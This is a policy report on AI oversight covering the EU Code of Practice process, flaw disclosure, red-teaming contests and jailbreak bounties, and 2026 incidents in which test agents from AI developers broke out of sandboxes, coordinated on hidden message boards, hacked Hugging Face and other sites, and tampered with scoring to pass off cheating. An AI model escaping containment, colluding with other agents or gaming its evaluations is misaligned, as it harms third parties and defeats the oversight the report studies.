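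Despite its concessions, the final safety chapter still requires extensive measures against misuse and on cybersecurity, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) in *Regulating AI Agents*. They find that the AI Act itself pays little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents. But they warn that the discretion the codes and standards leave to providers, and industry's part in writing standards, could weaken the rules in practice.

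Complaints about access are better documented than complaints about influence. Providers had workshops from the first month, but civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. At that point, according to one participant, officials said that only minor changes were still possible. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The secretary general of the European Writers Council never received a full list of participants and wrote down names from the screen to find allies. The council complained to Commissioner Virkkunen about a rushed procedure. Many organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them.

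The Commission had promised to send minutes of the provider workshops to all participants, but unnamed sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never arrived. It made sense to consult providers, because they know best whether a safety measure is feasible. But if the minutes never arrived, independent researchers could not use them to challenge doubtful claims, and the chairs had to judge those claims alone, which created a risk of informational capture.

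The last stage was the least open. After the comment period closed on 30 March 2025, the chairs revised the text for more than three months without publishing another draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) claims that during this time the Commission met bilaterally with a few leading American companies and gave only them access to the latest version. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, so the claim deserves some weight, though the article does not document it. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

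Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and the paying members of a think tank in the same consortium included Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to insiders, these contractors summarised written comments for the drafters, a task in which a small bias could go unnoticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are legal and are not automatically a conflict of interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman after what they described as silence from the Commission.

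Companies had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that "other stakeholders" heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper on the second draft, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the rules as overly prescriptive. Developers were 4% of the participants, but they had regular private meetings with the people who wrote the text. As with comments to American agencies, the number of participants is a poor guide to influence.

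The Commission said that providers had separate workshops because they were the companies that would have to follow the Code, and that the AI Office was keeping the discussions transparent. According to the Commission's account of the second draft, the chairs revised the text to clarify it, add detail and make it more proportionate, for example by lightening the duties of smaller companies. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require civil society to be included at all.

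Soder and Prović write that independent chairs who hear a broad forum may be more accessible and more legitimate than standards bodies, the usual alternative. They say these bodies allow limited public input, and some charge fees that keep small organisations out. They also note that inclusion can be a mere performance. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the process transparent and inclusive, and suggests that the AI Office and the chairs publish a report on its difficulties, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with powerful lobbyists. The comparison with standards bodies is fair, because hundreds of organisations saw three drafts and could object to each. That is how the in-house exemption came to public attention while the chairs could still remove it.

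MediaLaws is more critical, arguing that the tight schedule excluded people without an employer to pay for their time, and that the Commission avoided the question of fair access when it assessed the Code. The assessment, dated 1 August 2025, found the Code adequate even though the Code lacked the performance indicators that Article 56 mentions. MediaLaws also raises the concern that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor attached to EU institutions. This objection is weaker, since much of the relevant expertise was in North America and Britain, and barring foreigners would have made the AI Office more dependent on the companies.

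### Who signed

Because signing was voluntary, companies could demand changes in return for signing. Meta's top lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission had more leverage than it used, because it could have approved the Code without the companies' consent and made it the official basis for assessing compliance.

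Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety chapter. When Google committed to the Code, its Kent Walker said it risked slowing AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's overreach would "throttle" frontier models there. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the final version had mixed reviews from others. Some technology companies still thought it went beyond the Act, and civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

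### The Code since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could not punish anyone, and it used the Code as an agenda for private talks with providers about their risk assessments. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for when the dialogues are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the same page.

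The Code also affects companies that did not sign it. Mätzler explains that when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be meeting the contents of all three chapters in some other way. Meta can choose its own method, but officials are likely to compare it with the Code.

One set of requests covered safety, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said these requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, which fits the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15. A second set covered copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that this set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined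 the informal talks. Virkkunen put the number at about 20, so Mondaq may have counted both sets together.

The AI Office included guidance on how companies should carry out external evaluations with its safety requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The participants and chairs had spent months arguing over when a company needs an outside evaluator. Officials are now specifying how the evaluator should work, a sensible division of labour if models change faster than 1,000 people can agree on a text. Virkkunen explained that the models have become so advanced that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time.

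By early November the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was still analysing the replies, ECO reported. The office has around 125 staff for all its work, and it waited months for a chance to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. The signatures give officials a written commitment against which to check the companies' answers, but they do not guarantee safe conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke out of test environments in 2026.

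### NIST's public working group

The United States ran a larger exercise that was not backed by law. In June 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American government's AI testing centre, set up a public working group on generative AI, and more than 2,500 people joined. NIST used their input in a guide, published in July 2024, that describes twelve risks and suggests just over 200 actions for dealing with them. NIST staff decided what went into the guide, much as the chairs did for the Code in Brussels.

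The guide covers some of the same ground as the Code, including pre-release testing and incident reporting, but it is not binding. Companies do not sign it, and one that disregards it need not show that its own methods work as well. Soder and Prović describe an American approach in which the government spreads good practice and expects market incentives to lead companies to adopt it. Companies therefore had much less reason to fight over the wording. NIST can only recommend that a developer have outside experts test its model, whereas the AI Office can ask which experts did so and fine the developer for a misleading answer.

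## Outside testers, flaw reports and open evaluation tools

Companies choose most of the external evaluators that officials in Brussels now ask about. Many other outsiders test AI models uninvited, because anyone with an account can look for ways to make a model misbehave. Their findings make a model safer only if they reach someone who can fix the fault, and often they don't.

### How a flaw gets fixed

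Software companies and independent security researchers argued for years over how to handle flaws, and eventually settled on a procedure called coordinated disclosure:

1. Someone finds a flaw and records how to reproduce it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the company responsible, or to a coordinator who alerts every company affected.
3. The company's staff triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
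4. The company repairs the flaw while the finder keeps the details confidential, usually for 90 days.
5. The finder or the coordinator publishes the flaw, so that users can protect themselves and other companies can learn from it.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated flaw reports since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that no company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

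AI makes several of these steps harder. A language model may answer the same prompt safely nineteen times and dangerously the twentieth, so a single bad answer could reflect a new flaw or a known error rate. Many flaws also affect several companies' models, so a tester who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three accept anonymous reports, which matters to employees and to researchers who depend on a company's goodwill. Eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations, but there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. To identify the model, most ask only for its name, although developers also need to know its version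 and how the tester accessed it. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these systems existed. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting.

### Public testing at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in the White House account *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, calls it the first public event of its kind. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. According to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), participants had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. The challenges included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number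 or do a sum wrong.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%, but the slides give the acceptance rate as 45%, possibly because the judges left about 430 submissions ungraded.

Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, such as how to vote. A regulator that wants a crowd to look for a particular hazard may therefore have to assign people to it or pay them more to work on it.

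OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report, published the same year. The organisers concluded that ordinary users can mislead a model by accident. When people tell a chatbot about their opinions and circumstances, it may give them the answer they seem to want instead of a true one. The models usually matched an aggressive user's hostility without making it worse. The organisers also thought that data on this scale could help separate systematic faults from rare ones.

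The event was much less useful for measuring hazards. The data did not show which company's model produced each answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others added extra layers of protection. The 42% figure also does not measure how often ordinary users run into these faults, since the participants were trying to cause them and chose which conversations to submit. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), researchers at Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, said public red teaming was no substitute for other measures.

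A year later the organisers asked for better evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people at DEF CON tested OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 flaw reports. A panel that included the institute's own staff paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000 for reports showing that the model did not behave as documented.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one bad answer from a known weakness rather than a systematic fault. To keep people interested, it began to pay $50 for a single striking failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then submitted so many single "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. A security engineer who had complained about both decisions discussed them with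 the panel, learned to build a proper case, and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

The panel also learned from the reports that the event's version of OLMo used a safety filter more permissively than its members had expected. But each of the 200 reports needed something like a small peer review, which the panel had specialists in the room to do. A regulator with a public inbox would need a less laborious way to screen reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest ranking reporters by their past success, as commercial bounty platforms do. This would save time but put first-time reporters at the back of the queue, even a pharmacist who has noticed a model confusing two drugs.

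### Contests and bounties since 2025

Later contests have been larger or harder. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 conversations over about a week. Four got through all eight levels, one with a "universal" jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of dangerous questions. That spring the security company Gray Swan AI, with support from UK AISI, ran a contest against 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick the agents into breaking their rules, and over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The successes included unauthorised access to data and improper financial transactions.

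Only four of the 339 participants in the Anthropic contest finished, but one universal jailbreak was enough to show that the safeguard could be bypassed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using simple, already public methods.

The permanent bounty programmes publish far less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding against criteria that the researcher can't see. The agreement has no end date and may stop the researcher from warning another developer whose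 model has the same flaw. As a result, neither governments nor the public can tell how many serious flaws the programmes have found or how quickly the companies fixed them. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Redteaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* similarly criticises OpenAI's public contest because the company explained little about how it acts on what testers find.

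Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak with a few examples. Even if Google is right about how hard jailbreaks are to fix, its engineers need to know about one before they can start work on it.

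Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone may submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to its Fable 5 model over the model's cyber capabilities, within days of launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic treats cyberattacks more openly than biological weapons because of outside pressure more than the severity of the risk. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows these programmes well but also has a stake in how the field develops. If he and Barton-Cooper are right, a regulator could help outside testers a lot just by requiring every developer to open such a channel.

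### A shared channel for reports

In 2025, Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a common flaw-reporting system in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form, legal protection for testers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would tell all affected developers about a flaw and track their responses.

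FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built in 2026, puts some of this into practice. The reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the right authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields, and the tool produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can keep the file or choose who receives it, including developers, security agencies and public databases.

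FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The tool also does not format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could ask for a copy of every serious report, which would give it evidence that did not come from the companies. But a central collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports, whereas a regulator would have to store them securely.

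### Legal protection for testers

Most developers' terms of service forbid users to seek out harmful answers, which testers must do to find flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended researchers' accounts during work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing pictures. Companies could also sue testers under American laws against hacking and breaking copy protection. Some researchers therefore choose safer topics, share their results only with friends, or do no testing at all.

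They propose a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts, and offers an independent appeal if it suspends one by mistake. In return, testers must report flaws promptly, leave other users' data alone, and keep details confidential for an agreed period. The company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith.

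Criminals could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on behavior, so someone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to do harm loses the protection. A judge can apply that rule after the fact, but a company that notices a stranger asking about nerve agents has to decide at once. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for testers in advance. Hobbyists without an institution would still depend on the appeal, although some of the best testers are hobbyists.

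Developers have only partly adopted safe harbours. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope remained unclear. At the time, Meta and Anthropic still reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any firm can adopt. HackerOne modelled it on an earlier text that many companies use for ordinary software.

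American law has changed less. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, according to a report on HackerOne's text by CyberScoop, a trade news site. That policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it is unclear how far it covers research on harmful answers as opposed to security. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for AI safety research, largely because it thought the real obstacle was companies' control over their platforms. If so, copyright reform would help little, and a regulator would have to require companies to give researchers access.

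### Open software for testing models

Outsiders can also help to build the tests. In May 2024 UK AISI published Inspect, the software it uses to run model evaluations. Inspect records what the tester asked, what the model answered and how the answer scored in a standard format, so another person can examine a result or repeat the test. The 2024 DEF CON panel used this format for flaw reports. According to UK AISI, more than 50 people contributed to Inspect within its first few months, including staff of other governments' institutes and of frontier developers. The institute has since published a playbook describing how it tests models, with code that others can extend.

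A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds the tests themselves. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report that it contained more than 70 community-contributed evaluations after they had worked on it for eight months. They organised contributors into groups, checked that others could reproduce each test, and worked out how many times to repeat a question, since a model's answers vary between attempts. UK AISI, CAISI (now CAISSI) and METR all use the collection, according to *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers' funding page on Manifund.

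According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the maintainers now accept new code only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault in a test can still report it and upload the record of a run that demonstrates it, and the maintainers decide how serious it is. Giving up most public fixes is probably sensible for software that government testers rely on, because a badly written test could mislead all of them at once.

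### Errors in the benchmarks

Good software cannot make up for wrong answers in a test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check these results (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

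OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The company had paid programmers to screen the set in 2024. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

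A faulty test can make a model look weaker than it is, and memorised answers can make it look stronger. A regulator that based a legal threshold on such scores could miss a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one.

Expert authors and paid screeners missed the errors in both benchmarks, and organisations with staff and full access to the problems then carried out the audits. Outsiders had little chance to help with FrontierMath because Epoch keeps the problems unpublished so that models can't learn the answers. SWE-bench Verified is public, so anyone can check OpenAI's findings, but its problems can also end up in developers' training data. OpenAI has an interest in both benchmarks because it supports FrontierMath and its models compete on both.

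A regulator can partly avoid this dilemma by publishing its testing software and a sample of its questions while keeping the rest secret. It could then pay a few independent reviewers to check the secret questions, and use AI to suggest where to look, as Epoch did. The public could still help improve the tools and the sample, but the secret questions would depend on a small group of specialists.

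### The AI Incident Database

Some hazards are discovered only after a system has hurt someone. The AI Incident Database collects such cases from reports that anyone may submit. Sean McGregor, who also led the account of the 2024 DEF CON event, took the idea from aviation and started the database with support from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Each entry groups all the reports on one event. Two entries concern lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Another has 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

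The database held more than 300 incidents in 2022 and more than 750 by 2024. Editors read each submission, decide whether it meets the definition of an incident, and classify it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) explains that because every entry takes an editor's time, editors must choose between studying a few cases closely and covering many in less depth. The paper also proposes a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet caused harm, so that editors could keep those reports.

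Even careful editors can't supply facts that nobody has published. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that editors will often be unsure what caused an incident, how much harm it did, or how the system worked. Editors also judge incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits to catch misclassified entries, after finding three incidents that might not count under some definitions.

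Most entries in the database come from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), so its coverage reflects what interests journalists. Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6% of incidents in the 2025 analysis, more than any other company deploying AI. This may reflect how closely reporters follow the two firms as much as how dangerous their systems are.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters that an event must pass to enter an AI incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and report it; the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English speaker with money and influence passes easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes without drawing attention, in a country where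 few people speak English, may never be recorded.

Differences at each filter compound. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the five filters and another has a 50% chance, about 59% of the first kind will reach the database (0.9⁵) but only 3% of the second (0.5⁵). Even if both are equally common in the world, the first will appear about 19 times as often in the data.

A single well-documented entry can still alert a regulator to a hazard its own staff had not considered, and the bias matters less for that purpose. But it is a serious problem when officials want to know how common a hazard is or whether it is growing. Entries could increase because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because more journalists write about them. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know how many people use each system and how many failures never reached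 the press, and the developers hold most of that information.

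## Incident reports of 2026: who found out, who had access, who could act

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' systems. Outsiders were the first to notice some of these incidents, while others went unnoticed outside the company. In every case, the developer had the fullest records and was the only party that could stop the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

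The most serious incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, the online library of open models. In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public models, but intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI did not learn for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The dates below come from that article, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

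| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, repairs the affected system and later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
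| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own monitoring and shut them out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents and said the company had informed law enforcement, but the company could not tell which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had the agents' logs and several warnings, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what the team in May had seen. Meanwhile, the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own network, and they continued until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's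 announcement. Hugging Face could block the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could end the test.

OpenAI then let two staff members of the non-profit METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They were not paid. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

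The investigators also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents broke in to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could pass off cheating as legitimate work. This matters for safety rules because a developer can deal with stolen answers by hiding them better, but that would not stop agents from tampering with the record of what they did.

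The investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly everything. It first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

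OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A regulator checking compliance would need to know all of these. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

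The material was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A larger team or more time would have reduced this dependence, but the analysis had already used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free and few outside groups could pay for.

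### The Australian Medicare portal

Nobody in Australia noticed the next case until OpenAI reported it. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past activity by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI had taken 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it, 84 days in total. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to give even partial information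 sooner.

The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next, using emails and text messages released to parliament on 23 November. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and began to check the flaw on 14 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The institute has specialist staff who could have judged how serious the breach was, but nobody had arranged for such reports to reach it.

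Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents.

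By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Volunteers could not have done that search even with unlimited time, because the data is on OpenAI's computers.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*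 (2026). Axios reports that Meta also found its models had hacked real systems during testing.

One victim's public notice led to OpenAI's admission, which led to discoveries at two other companies. But the public largely has to trust what companies say such reviews found. When the Australian inquiry asked Anthropic about government websites, the company's head of safeguards replied that it had found no such cases. He may well be right, but no one without access to Anthropic's logs could confirm this.

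### The German wiki

Outsiders did much more in a fourth case. OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, as a message board for about two months from May, making more than 15,000 edits. A moderator started deleting the pages in June, but the public heard nothing until two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found them in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity.

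They linked the edits to OpenAI without the company's help. Their evidence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, was that about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters published the findings. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

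Outside researchers made the hijacking of a German wiki public; people who already knew about it had not disclosed it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits the researchers, not OpenAI, with finding the activity. This is only partly right, because the article also notes that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company spoke.

Publication led to more discoveries within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nobody had independently confirmed much of this, and the volunteers could not tell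 which company had run most of the agents. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers attributed newly found activity to the agents that had edited the wiki, and saw signs of it before and after the two months they had first identified. A developer could answer these questions by checking its logs.

### Who had to be told, and who could act

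American law may not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same terms. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require injury, death or very large damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They object that officials often cannot know whether a case meets these conditions without the information a report is supposed to provide.

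A California official reached a firmer conclusion, telling a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. State prosecutors used their general powers instead. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and others asked the company to preserve its documents.

European reporting rules also have gaps. Signatories to the Code of Practice have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW notes that no obvious deadline covers a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable damage, as on the German wiki. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI complied.

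According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now act on what it learns, for example by requiring a provider to reduce a risk. But its powers took effect after the Hugging Face attack, and the main model in that attack was never on the market. Even a regulator with clear authority over internal tests could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the run without knowing that it was going wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff turned down the quickest remedy on 27 June.

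### Levels of access

These inquiries reached different conclusions partly because the people who ran them had different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) gives the standard account of what each kind allows. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the model, which lets evaluators examine its internal calculations or retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the records around the model, including its training data, documentation and internal test results.

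| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the product on sale can do something harmful | Whether a failed attempt means the model lacks the ability |
| Deeper model access | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and how the model behaves without its safeguards | How the company uses the model and what its staff already know |
| Internal records | What happened in an incident, who knew and when | How the model would behave in a new situation |

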